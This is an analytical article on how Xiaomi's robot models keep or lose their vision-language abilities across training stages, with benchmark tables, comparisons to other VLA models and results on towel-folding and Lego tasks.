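The benefit is speed. *MambaAct* (2026) calls ten steps a common choice and finds that they take 70% of π0.5's total computing time, although the network that runs at each step is much smaller than the VLM. With five steps, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 needs 80 milliseconds per chunk on an RTX 4090, and the arms carry out two or three actions in that time.

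### What mixing protects, and what freezing protects

In step one, mixing image-text samples with the robot data reduces forgetting while the VLM's weights are changing. These samples play the same role as the language error in the toy example. They cannot rule out forgetting, because the weights may not recover fully and the samples cannot cover everything the original VLM could do.

While the VLM is frozen in step two, its weights don't change, however large the DiT's errors are. This is especially useful at the beginning, when the DiT's weights are random. Driess and colleagues found that letting errors from an untrained action network flow into a VLM made robots worse at following instructions. Some developers train both networks at once but block those errors from reaching the VLM, as *LabVLA* (2026) does with the same Qwen3-VL backbone. Xiaomi instead trains the two networks in separate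 steps.

Xiaomi could have skipped step one and frozen the original Qwen3-VL from the start, which would have preserved all its image-text ability without any image-text data. Driess and colleagues tried this approach with PaliGemma, and the robot's performance at folding shirts was 0%. They think this is because a VLM that has never trained on robot data lacks good enough features for control. They argue that shielding a VLM from the action network's errors makes sense only if the VLM also learns to predict actions in some other way. Xiaomi's VLM does so through Choice Policies.

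PaliGemma is older and smaller than Qwen3-VL, so the result might have been less extreme with Xiaomi's backbone. Xiaomi does not report training a DiT on an untouched Qwen3-VL, which would have shown how much step one contributes. It also gives no comparison between Choice Policies and text-like action tokens, so it is unclear whether the method used in step one affects how much the VLM forgets.

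Freezing the VLM also limits the DiT. If the DiT needs a detail that the VLM's features do not contain, such as the exact position of a fold, step two cannot add it. The DiT can only learn to use the existing features better. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes training the VLM and the DiT together, with no frozen step, so Xiaomi may have come to see freezing as too restrictive or the extra step as unnecessary.

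Freezing the VLM in step two cannot restore abilities lost in step one. Xiaomi's robot-only variant trained without image-text data in step one, so freezing its VLM afterward could only preserve the resulting loss. The full model's VLM also ends pre-training with exactly the weights it had after step one, so any image-text ability it lacks compared with Qwen3-VL must have been lost during step one, while Xiaomi was mixing robot and image-text data.

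## How much of the original model's ability survived?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 kept most of Qwen3-VL's ability to answer questions about images, but it lost far more on some kinds of question than on others. After pre-training, Xiaomi tested its VLM and the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on ten standard benchmarks with about 40,500 questions in total. Xiaomi's VLM averaged 71.0 across the ten benchmarks, about 93% of the original's 76.5.

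Because Xiaomi froze the VLM in step two, the scores show only the effect of step one. They also come from before the model was adapted to any particular robot, and Xiaomi gives none from afterwards. The table lists the results from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, starting with the benchmark on which the VLM kept the most of its original ability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Share kept |
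|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical scenes, for robots | 400 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 102% |
| SEED-Bench | Details of images and spatial relations | 14,233 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 100% |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the image | 9,000 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 99% |
| AI2D | Understanding science diagrams | 3,088 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 96% |
| MMBench | A broad mix of visual skills | 4,329 | 88.7 | 84.4 | 95% |
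| MME | Perception and simple reasoning | 2,374 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 94% |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 1,731 | 78.0 | 72.0 | 92% |
| MMMU | Expert-level problems in many subjects | 900 | 51.7 | 46.2 | 89% |
| ScienceQA | School science | 2,017 | 92.7 | 79.4 | 86% |
| ChartQA | Reading and interpreting charts | 2,500 | 76.8 | 59.2 | 77% |

POPE and MME are yes-or-no tests. POPE questions are about whether an object is in the image, and the hardest ones are about absent objects that usually appear with the things shown, such as a fork when there is only a plate. The model writes its own answers for TextVQA and ChartQA. The other six tests mostly offer lettered options.

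(Two of the paper's references are wrong. The one for SEED-Bench leads to a benchmark on seed science, and the one for ChartQA leads to a paper on knowledge graphs. The descriptions and sizes fit the well-known image benchmarks of those names.)

### Does it match the original?

The pre-trained model scores within two points of the underlying VLM on ERQA, SEED-Bench and POPE, but trails it by 13 points on ScienceQA and almost 18 on ChartQA. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* claims a match on "several" general benchmarks and on ERQA in its introduction, and its results section says the model trails slightly on most of the general ones. That description is closer to these scores than the one on Xiaomi's project page, which says the model "matches the performance of the underlying pre-trained VLM".

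The share of a score kept can make a loss look small when the original score was nearly perfect. Xiaomi's VLM kept 86% of Qwen3-VL's ScienceQA score, but it got 20.6% of the questions wrong, nearly three times Qwen3-VL's 7.3%.

The measured loss also depends on how the scores are averaged. If each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, Xiaomi's VLM gave about 1,400 fewer correct answers than the original. Roughly half of that difference comes from ChartQA and ScienceQA, which have only 11% of the questions. SEED-Bench and POPE have 57% of the questions and show very little loss. Pooling all the questions therefore gives a loss of 3.4 points, while averaging the ten benchmarks gives about 5.5.

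ERQA is the only benchmark on which Xiaomi's VLM did better than the original, by 0.8 points, or three questions out of 400. Xiaomi suggests that the image-text data made from robot recordings is responsible, but three questions are too few to support any explanation. Even if the two models had differed on only those three questions, and were equally able, Xiaomi's VLM would have got all three right by chance one time in eight.

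With only 400 questions, an ERQA score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points in either direction, so the test can't rule out a modest loss. Xiaomi's explanation is still plausible, since the other nine scores fell by 6.3 points on average and the ERQA score did not fall. Checking it would take a much larger test of robot scenes.

### A second measurement of the original

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Alibaba's own scores for the same 4B model, and most are higher than the ones Xiaomi measured. Alibaba reports 84.6 on ChartQA to Xiaomi's 76.8, 84.1 on AI2D to Xiaomi's 81.6, and 41.3 on ERQA to Xiaomi's 40.0. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored slightly above Xiaomi's ERQA figure for the original model but slightly below Alibaba's. On MMBench, Xiaomi's figure for the original model is higher, at 88.7 to Alibaba's 83.9, though Alibaba used version 1.1 of the test and Xiaomi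 may have used another.

Alibaba's and Xiaomi's scores for the original model differ most on MMMU, where Alibaba reports 67.4 and Xiaomi reports 51.7. This gap of almost 16 points is nearly three times the loss that Xiaomi found after robot training.

Xiaomi's pair of scores is still the right one to compare, assuming it tested both models in the same way. Dividing Xiaomi's result by Alibaba's would give 69% retention on MMMU and 101% on MMBench, but neither figure would mean much. The MMMU gap suggests, though, that Xiaomi's set-up didn't bring out Qwen3-VL's full ability. One possible reason is that Alibaba let the model reason at length before answering, while Xiaomi asked for a short answer. If so, Xiaomi's test would have missed any damage to long, step-by-step reasoning.

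### Why charts suffered most

The paper shows some of the VLM's failures alongside its successes. The model struggled with complicated numerical reasoning about dense charts, and in counting tasks it sometimes wrote a number as a word when the test required a digit.

Xiaomi calls the second kind a minor formatting error, which is fair from a user's point of view. A person who asks how many towels are on the table will be happy with either "three" or "3". A scoring program that compares text may accept only one of them, so the VLM may have lost some points because of how it wrote its answers, not because it misunderstood the images. Xiaomi does not report how many of the lost points were due to formatting.

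Chart questions are also easy to get wrong because one question can require several steps. To work out how much sales grew between two years, a model has to find both bars, read both values and subtract. Suppose a chart question takes four steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 93.6% of the time would answer 76.8% of the questions correctly, which is Qwen3-VL's score. At 87.7% per step, it would answer 59.2% correctly, which is the score of Xiaomi's VLM. In this example, a loss of about six points per step, close to what the model lost on several other benchmarks, is enough to lower the chart score by almost 18 points.

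The drop on ScienceQA is harder to explain in this way, and part of the damage may be unrelated to robot actions. Alibaba used more than next-token prediction to train Qwen3-VL. It improved the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. It also describes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, including a reward for following instructions about format and length.

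Xiaomi then trained the VLM on web captions and public question sets by plain next-token prediction. That could have undone some of Alibaba's post-training even without any robot data. The format rewards should have discouraged mistakes like writing "three" for "3".

Xiaomi could separate the effects of the image-text data and the robot data by training Qwen3-VL on the 80 million image-text samples alone. Any loss in that model would come from those samples, and any further loss in Xiaomi-Robotics-0 would come from the robot data. The only comparison model in the paper was instead trained without the image-text data.

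### What a score of zero means

That comparison model, the robot-only variant, scored 0.0 on all ten benchmarks, which is far worse than guessing. Answering "yes" to every POPE question would be right about half the time. On a test like ERQA, with 400 four-option questions, guessing would get about 100 right, and the chance of getting none right is about 1 in 10⁵⁰.

A model that scores zero on such a test is much more likely to be giving answers that the scoring program can't use than avoiding the right answer every time, which would take a lot of knowledge. Robot training without text can leave a VLM producing fragments or repeated symbols, and a program that looks for "yes", "no" or a letter can't mark these as correct.

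Other training has caused a similar collapse in the same Qwen3-VL model. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that the model's POPE score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%, or about four correct answers out of 9,000.

The zeros are strong evidence that the image-text data preserved the VLM's ability to produce answers, but they don't reliably show how much knowledge the robot-only variant lost. A model that can no longer put an answer into words scores zero even if it still recognises a fork in the image.

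Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, found signs that much of a model's knowledge can survive training on robot data. They trained a VLA based on Qwen2-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, on robot data alone. It scored zero on every benchmark and, in their description, only murmured when asked a question. They then added short passages of reasoning, all written to a fixed template, to the robot data, and the scores rose well above zero.

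DiffusionVLA, the model in their results that trains on such passages, scored 43.1 on AI2D, compared with 74.7 for Qwen2-VL and about 25 for guessing. Templated sentences about picking and placing teach a model nothing about science diagrams, so DiffusionVLA must have kept some of that ability from Qwen2-VL and regained the means to express it. But it scored only 7.5 on TextVQA, compared with 79.7 for Qwen2-VL, so practice at producing text did not restore all of the original model's abilities.

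Other evidence suggests that some knowledge is really lost. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compares OpenVLA, an open robot model from 2024, with the VLM it came from by measuring success at tasks. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every area of knowledge, with the largest drops on traffic signs, arrows, public information symbols and weather. Only its knowledge of colours stayed at the original level. The researchers think OpenVLA lost knowledge that was never needed for its robot training data, and kept its knowledge of colours because colour helps in picking the right object.

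Even this test could miss some surviving knowledge, since a model might recognise a weather symbol without being able to connect it to a movement. A more direct test would compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "yes" and "no", or to the letters A to D, and count the most probable one as its answer. The model would then always give an answer, and any score clearly above guessing would reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in its written output. Outsiders can't run this test on the robot-only variant because Xiaomi has not released it.

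### How other robot models scored

Xiaomi ran the same ten benchmarks on three other VLAs. Physical Intelligence trained π0 without image-text data, while the training data for π0.5 and MolmoAct included some. The rows are ordered by answer format, which matters for the results.

| Benchmark | Answer format | π0 | π0.5 | MolmoAct | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
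| MME | Yes or no | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| TextVQA | Own words | 1.4 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| ChartQA | Own words | 0.0 | 0.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| SEED-Bench | Letter | 0.0 | 21.5 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| MMBench | Letter | 0.0 | 22.1 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| AI2D | Letter | 0.0 | 14.4 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| MMMU | Mostly letter | 0.1 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| ScienceQA | Letter | 0.0 | 28.0 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| ERQA | Letter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 40.8 |

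Almost all of π0.5's points come from tests with lettered options. On most of those tests, it scored about as well as random guessing or somewhat worse. Scores below chance would be expected if some of its answers contained no letter. It scored zero on the yes-or-no tests, where guessing should earn about 50%. The most likely explanation is that π0.5 could often produce a letter but hardly ever a "yes" or a "no", so its scores are a poor measure of its knowledge.

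MMBench could be an exception. The paper mentions "circular evaluation", which repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. If Xiaomi scored the test this way, random guessing would succeed on a four-option question only 0.4% of the time, and 22.1 would be a sign of real knowledge. If Xiaomi scored each repetition separately, 22.1 is no better than chance. The paper doesn't specify which method Xiaomi used.

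Another group's tests show how much the results depend on the set-up. *Actions as Language* (2025) tests π0.5 and MolmoAct, among other models, using several of the same benchmarks as Xiaomi.

| Benchmark | π0.5, Xiaomi's test | π0.5, *Actions as Language* | MolmoAct, Xiaomi's test | MolmoAct, *Actions as Language* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 14.4 | 27.0 | 72.0 | 2.0 |
| MMBench | 22.1 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.1 |
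| MMMU | 19.9 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 28.4 |
| TextVQA | 0.0 | 10.0 | 67.3 | 57.5 |
| ChartQA | 0.5 | 5.1 | 57.1 | 55.9 |

MolmoAct's scores on science diagrams are either high or very low, depending on who tested it. The results for π0.5 on MME are just as far apart. Xiaomi reports a score of zero, while *Actions as Language* reports 1,061.9 on the benchmark's original points scale, not far below the 1,205.8 of Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary VLM from Google.

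Both VLAs take images from several cameras, but a benchmark question usually has only one image. *Actions as Language* used that image as the main camera's input and masked the other cameras. Xiaomi does not explain how it handled this, and different choices could account for some of the disagreement.

OpenVLA's results in the same comparison are even stranger. It scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of MMBench and zero on the English one, though the VLM it came from was better in English. It also scored 26.3 on MMMU, where Zhou and colleagues reported zero. Some scoring programs pick an option at random when they can't find an answer in the output, so a model that produced only gibberish would score about 25%.

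Aissi and colleagues tested π0.5 in a way that is less sensitive to format. They had it write captions and measured how much the wording overlapped with captions written by people. It scored 9.4, against 33.6 for PaliGemma, the VLM it came from. The low score fits with the broken captions that still named objects in the scene. Merging the two models' weights restored most of the score, but that doesn't prove π0.5 had kept the knowledge, since the merged model also contained PaliGemma's weights.

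MolmoAct is the only one of the three that competes with Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in Xiaomi's test. It scored almost 12 points higher on ScienceQA and lower on the other nine benchmarks. Xiaomi's higher average means that its VLM answers more questions correctly, but not that it forgot less. MolmoAct started from a different VLM, and Xiaomi doesn't report that VLM's scores before robot training. Readers can calculate how much ability survived only for Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

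### Which abilities did Xiaomi check?

In coverage of the launch, Gasgoo reported that the model had retained object detection and visual question answering, and Gizmochina listed logical reasoning as well. The evidence for these three abilities varies a good deal.

The evidence is strongest for visual question answering, which all ten benchmarks test in some form. In one of the paper's examples, the VLM described a bird's brownish-grey back, white underside and greenish legs. In another, it judged that a man was holding something like a corn dog, and noted that the sign on a nearby food stand listed corn dogs. Xiaomi chose these examples, so they show what the VLM can do but not how often it succeeds.

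Reasoning survived less evenly. The VLM kept 89% of the original score on MMMU and 86% on ScienceQA, and scored about the same on ERQA. Recognition seems to have suffered less, because the losses on SEED-Bench and POPE were tiny. Most of these tests require both skills, so they don't separate them cleanly. For example, the model can get a science question wrong because it misread the picture.

Xiaomi reports no score for object detection. It trained the VLM to locate objects, using the grounding data described earlier, but none of the ten benchmarks requires the model to output a box or coordinates. Some questions in SEED-Bench and MMBench are about where an object is, but the model only has to choose from lettered options. POPE tests only whether the model can tell if an object is present, so a VLM could correctly answer that there is a towel in the image and still draw the box around a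 tray.

Alibaba ran suitable tests on the original model, Qwen3-VL-4B. In RefCOCO, a model gets a phrase such as "the towel on the left" and must draw a box around that object. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap score with the correct box is at least 0.5, so the two towel boxes in the earlier example, at 0.67, would pass. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 89.0 on RefCOCO and 48.2 on ODinW-13, which requires a model to find every object that belongs to a list of categories.

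Xiaomi's VLM may do as well as that or better, given how much practice it had at locating objects. Or it may have lost precision, as the ChartQA result suggests. The scores Xiaomi published aren't enough to tell which.

Xiaomi trained the VLM on captioning and planning, and the paper includes sample captions, but no benchmark in the set scores a caption or a plan for a task such as clearing a table. ERQA tests whether a model can choose the right answer about a physical scene, which is easier than writing out the steps of a plan. Alibaba's report also has results on video, long documents and the control of computer programs, none of which Xiaomi tested after robot training.

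Outsiders could fairly easily fill the gap in the object detection results, because the weights of both Qwen3-VL and the pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are public. They would need to check how each model writes its bounding boxes, then run RefCOCO on both in the same way. If Xiaomi's training data gave coordinates as fractions of the image and the scoring program used another scale, an accurate detector would score close to zero.

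## What happens to those abilities when the model is adapted to a particular robot?

Before Xiaomi-Robotics-0 can do a task such as folding a towel, Xiaomi trains it further on recordings of that task. This stage, called post-training, uses trajectories from the target robot and no image-text data, and in at least one version Xiaomi also unfreezes the VLM. These are the conditions under which VLMs lose their image and language abilities. The results in the previous section are for the pre-trained model, not the versions that ran the robots, and Xiaomi has published no image-text scores for those versions.

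### Which weights change

Xiaomi has two post-training methods, one for synchronous execution, in which the robot's arms stop while the model computes its next action chunk, and one for asynchronous execution, in which they continue with the current chunk.

In the synchronous method, Xiaomi unfreezes both the VLM and the DiT and continues training with flow matching. For the asynchronous method, which Xiaomi used for the main version in its robot experiments, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* describes changes to the DiT but does not specify whether the VLM stays frozen. The published scores would still hold if it does, because the VLM would answer questions about images exactly as it did before. Otherwise, it could have lost anything from a few points to the ability to answer at all.

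The VLM is probably trained in both cases, because the paper mentions freezing it only for the second step of pre-training. Readers can check this in the post-training code that Xiaomi released in April, which has to specify which weights to update.

Once the VLM is unfrozen, the DiT's errors can change the VLM's weights for the first time. The danger Driess and colleagues found with an untrained action network is smaller here because the DiT has already learned to generate actions. But its errors still measure only movement, so they don't penalise the VLM for losing language ability.

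### How much further training

Xiaomi post-trained the model separately for Lego disassembly and towel folding.

| | Pre-training | Lego | Towels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Samples per update | 32,768 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Samples drawn in total | 1.31 billion | 82 million | 164 million |
| Image-text data | One sample in seven, in step one | None | None |

Post-training uses one-sixteenth as many samples as pre-training for Lego and one-eighth as many for towels, but it updates the weights as many times as pre-training or twice as many. The number of updates is probably the better guide to forgetting, because Xiaomi used AdamW, a training method in which the size of each update depends mainly on a setting called the learning rate and much less on the size of the errors. Xiaomi doesn't report the learning rate, and a low enough one would keep the weights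 close to where they started.

The toy example from the first section shows that the effect on language also depends on whether the new robot requires different weights. Pre-training on both kinds of data left the weights at (1, 2), where language and actions both work. Suppose a new robot requires w1 + w2 = 4 instead of 3. Training on actions alone raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 2.5), and language is off by 0.5. If training had included the language error, it would have ended at (1, 3). But if the new robot still requires w1 + w2 = 3, the action error is already zero and the weights don't change.

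The towel and Lego versions may be fairly close to that harmless case. Xiaomi's towel and Lego recordings were part of the pre-training data, so the model had trained on both tasks before post-training. If post-training reused all of those recordings, it went through the Lego data about 2.2 times and the towel data 3.8 times.

A new task is a harder case. With the April code release, Xiaomi showed the model putting earbuds into their charging cases, a task it learned from 20 hours of data. The robot has to put each earbud in the correct slot, and according to the project page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, it inserted three sets in a row without failing. Twenty hours is only about 2.2 million timesteps, so training with the Lego settings would repeat them 38 times, and every image would show much the same table, cases and earbuds. Xiaomi doesn't report the settings it used for this task or what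 the VLM could still do afterwards.

### Hints from other models

*PriorVLA* (2026) comes closest to providing the missing measurement. It presents a method for adapting a VLA while protecting what it already knows. The researchers asked a VLA questions about images before and after adapting it to robot tasks. Before adaptation, it answered all of them coherently. It kept less of this ability after ordinary full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, than after adaptation with their method. They describe the questions as qualitative probes, not a benchmark, so the result indicates that the ability declined but not by how much.

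*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tests knowledge through a robot's actions instead of its answers. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, which had already been trained on robot actions, on a small set of pick-and-place recordings. It then performed noticeably worse in some areas of knowledge, including colours and the states of objects. The decline on colour is surprising, because in *Don't Blind Your VLA* colour was the one area in which OpenVLA still matched the VLM it came from. The two tests differ, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but a second round of robot training may well damage knowledge that survived the first.

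Neither result is about Xiaomi's model. According to He and Xu, the evidence on whether web knowledge survives action training is thin. The evidence for the last stage of training is even thinner.

Xiaomi shares five post-trained versions of the model on Hugging Face, each tuned for a benchmark: one for LIBERO, two for CALVIN and two for SimplerEnv. It would be fairly easy to put the same image questions to the LIBERO version and the pre-trained one, which would show how much of its ability to answer them the model loses in post-training, at least in simulation. The shared versions do not include the ones that handled Lego, towels or earbuds.

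### When the model copies its own movements

A different problem is that asynchronous execution makes the robot stop responding to what its cameras show. The arms carry out two or three more actions while the model computes the next chunk. If the new chunk began with a different movement from the current one, the arms would jerk. Xiaomi therefore gives the DiT the next few actions of the current chunk, called the action prefix, and the DiT generates actions that continue from them.

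Suppose the arms have carried out 20 of 30 actions when the computer starts on the next chunk. Actions 21, 22 and 23 become the prefix. The arms carry them out while the computer works, then switch to the new chunk at its fourth action. In training, Xiaomi varies the length of the prefix from zero to six actions, enough to cover a delay of 200 milliseconds.

The prefix makes the movement smooth, but it also lets the DiT get most predictions nearly right by continuing the prefix, without using the images or the instruction. An arm moving at 15 centimetres per second covers only half a centimetre between timesteps, so each action is very similar to the last. Continuing the prefix fails when something goes wrong and the robot needs to do something else.

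Xiaomi saw the result in a version of the model that had the prefix but none of the remedies. The robot flattens a towel by flinging it. When the gripper had caught several layers at once, flinging couldn't open the towel, and the robot should have let go and taken a new grip. Instead, it often flung the towel repeatedly. Xiaomi thinks the DiT was copying its earlier actions and not attending to the images, and reports that the version with the remedies avoided these loops.

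### Making copying harder

Xiaomi's main remedy limits which earlier actions the DiT can use. Normally, each action in the chunk can draw on all the ones before it, including the whole prefix. In post-training, Xiaomi lets it draw only on the last few. The paper calls this a Λ-shaped (lambda-shaped) attention mask. It doesn't give the number of actions, but with a limit of three and a prefix of three, the start of a chunk would look like this:

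| Action to generate | Earlier actions it can draw on | Prefix actions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5th | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 6th | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 7th | 4, 5, 6 | None |

Every action can still use the robot state and the VLM's features for the images and the instruction. The fourth action can also use the prefix directly, so it continues the movement under way. The seventh has no direct access to the prefix and has to rely more on the camera images.

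Some information about the prefix can still reach later actions indirectly. After the DiT's first layer, the features of the fourth action contain some of this information, which can reach the seventh action in the next layer. The mask probably makes copying harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

When there is a prefix, Xiaomi also compares the model's current prediction with the recorded actions and gives more weight in training to samples with larger errors. Copying gives small errors while a towel is moving steadily through the air and large ones when the person in the recording lets go to take a new grip. If the weight were proportional to the error, a sample with an error of 0.5 would count five times as much as one with an error of 0.1, so the rare moments when copying fails would have more influence on training.

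Xiaomi also takes two smaller measures. It adds 10 to the position numbers of the actions still to be generated, which helps the DiT tell them apart from the prefix. According to the project page, it also hides some of the prefix at random during training, but always leaves the last few actions visible. That step isn't in the February paper, so Xiaomi may have added it later.

Xiaomi tested the model with the remedies and without them, but not with one at a time, so the towel experiment can't show which remedy stopped the flinging.

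### Using an image and talking about it

None of these remedies trains the VLM to answer questions. They affect how the DiT uses the VLM's features, which is separate from the VLM's ability to express those features in words.

A robot can have the ability to answer questions about what it sees without the ability to act on it, and vice versa. In the flinging loop, the VLM's features may have contained enough information to tell that the towel was still bunched up, without the DiT using it. In another of Xiaomi's demonstrations, the robot picks two towels out of the tray by mistake and puts one back before folding. It has to distinguish two towels from one to do that, but it doesn't have to be able to answer "How many towels are there?"

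A model can learn to ignore instructions even more easily. If every towel recording comes with the same instruction, the model can predict the actions just as well without understanding it. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the Alibaba team behind Qwen3-VL, describes how a model fine-tuned heavily on one benchmark may score better by recognising repeated scenes and tasks while becoming less sensitive to the instruction.

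The Qwen team's remedy is to mix the pre-training data most similar to the new task back in during fine-tuning. The team treats this as optional and left it out of its main experiments to keep the comparison with other models fair. That choice points to a wider problem with how VLAs are usually compared, which favours models that closely fit the benchmark's own data and doesn't penalise forgetting.

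### How Xiaomi changed the recipe

Xiaomi presented its successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on 16 July 2026. The open release that TechNode reported in August includes code for post-training on real robots. The new recipe keeps image-text data in the mix for longer, and it no longer trains the VLM and the DiT in separate steps. Both learn at the same time, from a single combined error:

L = L_flow + L_regression + 0.1 × L_text

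L_flow is the DiT's flow-matching error. L_regression is the VLM's error in predicting actions with Choice Policies, and L_text is its next-token error on the image-text data. Unlike in step two of the old recipe, the VLM is never frozen, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* doesn't mention blocking the DiT's errors from reaching it. Protection for the VLM's image-text abilities depends on L_text, which has a weight of only 0.1.

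| | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main action data in pre-training | About 200 million robot timesteps | Over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers |
| Training of the VLM and DiT | VLM first, then DiT with the VLM frozen | Both together |
| Image-text data | Over 80 million samples | The same dataset |
| Image-text to action data in pre-training | 1:6, in step one only | 1:9 |
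| Loss weight on text | Not reported | 0.1 |
| Data in post-training | One robot's trajectories | About 10,000 hours from several robots and hand-held grippers |
| Image-text share in post-training | None | 5% |
| Published image-text scores | Ten benchmarks, after pre-training | None |

On average, image-text data makes up 5% of the samples at this stage, half its share in pre-training. Another 5% comes from public robot datasets, 5% from gripper recordings with written instructions, and 85% from Xiaomi's own robots. By the same calculation as for pre-training, text's weight relative to actions falls from 1:90 to 1:190 if the software averages errors over the whole batch, and stays at 1:10 if it averages text and action errors separately.

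As in the toy example, even a weak pull towards language may be enough if training lasts long enough. It is unclear whether post-training lasts long enough for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, because Xiaomi doesn't give the number of steps, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports any image-text scores. Xiaomi says it included the image-text data to preserve the VLM's abilities, but no published result shows whether it did.

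Another team did track these abilities while training a VLM on a mix of robot tasks and question-answering data (*A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026). The model's accuracy on image questions fell and fluctuated at first, then partly recovered and became steadier, much like the language weight in the toy example.

| Benchmark | Before robot training | At the end |
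|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| ERQA | 47.3 | 41.0 |
| CV-Bench-2D | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 92.6 | 87.6 |

The 5.5-point loss on MMMU happens to equal the one Xiaomi measured for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but on ERQA this model lost 6.3 points while Xiaomi's lost none. The researchers expect that broader and more varied question-answering data would reduce the damage. The early dip suggests a risk for developers who mix in image-text data, since a short post-training run might end before the scores recover.

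### The step after post-training

For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, "post-training" means fitting the model to one robot or task. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, it is a broad stage that includes many household tasks and several types of robot, and the resulting model can work in new rooms without further training. Used in that form, the model was trained on image-text data until the end of its training, unlike any version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 that ran a robot.

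To teach Xiaomi-Robotics-1 unfamiliar jobs, Xiaomi fine-tuned it further to pack phones, load laundry, refill a printer and pack boxes, using 36 hours of recordings in one experiment and 144 in another. It reused the asynchronous recipe from Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which trains only on robot trajectories, and the paper mentions no image-text data at this step. The version that refills printers may therefore be as prone to losing its image and language abilities as the earlier one that folded towels.

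Xiaomi did add text to the fine-tuning for one simulated benchmark, VLABench, which includes tasks that need common sense or several steps of reasoning. It also trained the model, with a probability of 50%, to write out its reasoning about the task. This keeps the VLM producing sentences, but only about the robot's current task, which is a narrow range of text like the templated reasoning that restored only some of DiffusionVLA's abilities.

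## Does keeping image-text abilities make the robot act better?

Training on image-text data seems to help robots somewhat, mainly on tasks with varied objects and instructions, but the evidence for this comes from other models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did very well on standard robot benchmarks, but Xiaomi did not report its robot-only variant's results on them, so it is unclear how much of that success, if any, came from the image-text data.

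### Familiar tasks in simulation

Xiaomi tested the model on three simulated benchmarks after fine-tuning it on each benchmark's data. It had the best average result on each among the models compared in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Demonstrations from the same four sets of tasks | 98.7% success |
| CALVIN, familiar environment | Environments A, B, C and D | 4.80 tasks out of 5 |
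| CALVIN, new environment | Environments A, B and C | 4.75 tasks out of 5 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, matched visuals | Recordings of the real robot | 85.5% success |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot, varied visuals | Recordings of the real robot | 74.7% success |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | Recordings of the real arm | 79.2% success |

Image-text data has little room to improve results on LIBERO, because EO-1, the best earlier model in Xiaomi's comparison, already succeeded 98.2% of the time. π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time despite scoring close to zero on every image-text test, so a robot can evidently do these tasks without being able to answer questions about them.

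CALVIN is more informative because one of its two settings leaves the test environment, D, out of the training data. The robot gets 1,000 chains of five instructions, and the score is the average number it completes in a row per chain. Leaving D out lowered Xiaomi-Robotics-0's score by only 0.05. The score of FLOWER, the strongest earlier model, fell by 0.14, from 4.67 to 4.53.

Preserving the VLM might explain the smaller loss, since it was trained on far more kinds of scenes than any robot dataset contains. But Xiaomi's model also differed from FLOWER in its robot data and design, and either difference could have had the same effect.

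In SimplerEnv, the model learns from recordings of real robots and then controls simulated copies of them. The simulated images look slightly different from the real ones, so the model has to cope with the change. When the simulator also varied the visuals at random, success with the Google robot fell by almost 11 points. Xiaomi takes the overall results as a sign of robust visual generalisation. That is a fair reading, but the results don't show which part of the training made the model robust.

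### Towels and Lego bricks

The towel test used real robot arms and six different towels. Each version or model folded towels for two 30-minute sessions, and any attempt that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. The main version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 folded 1.2 towels per minute, while the other three each folded about one. That is a difference of roughly 12 towels over the full hour.

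This lead in speed came from post-training and the way the robot ran the model, not from image-text data, because two of the three competitors were also versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with the same pre-training. One paused between action chunks, and the other lacked Xiaomi's measures to stop the model from copying its earlier actions.

The third competitor was π0.5, which Xiaomi had fine-tuned on the same task. It folded towels about as fast as the two slower versions of Xiaomi's model, despite scoring very poorly on the image-text tests. A robot may not need much general knowledge about images when it has hundreds of hours of towel recordings to learn from.

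In the Lego task, the robot took apart structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks, as well as a mixed set of 34 bricks, and sorted the bricks by colour. All four systems sorted similar shares of the bricks correctly. The two that paused between action chunks did slightly better, which Xiaomi attributes to more responsive movement. When movement is less responsive, the grip can be less precise, and a brick under tension may shoot out of the workspace. Xiaomi's main version sorted the most bricks per minute.

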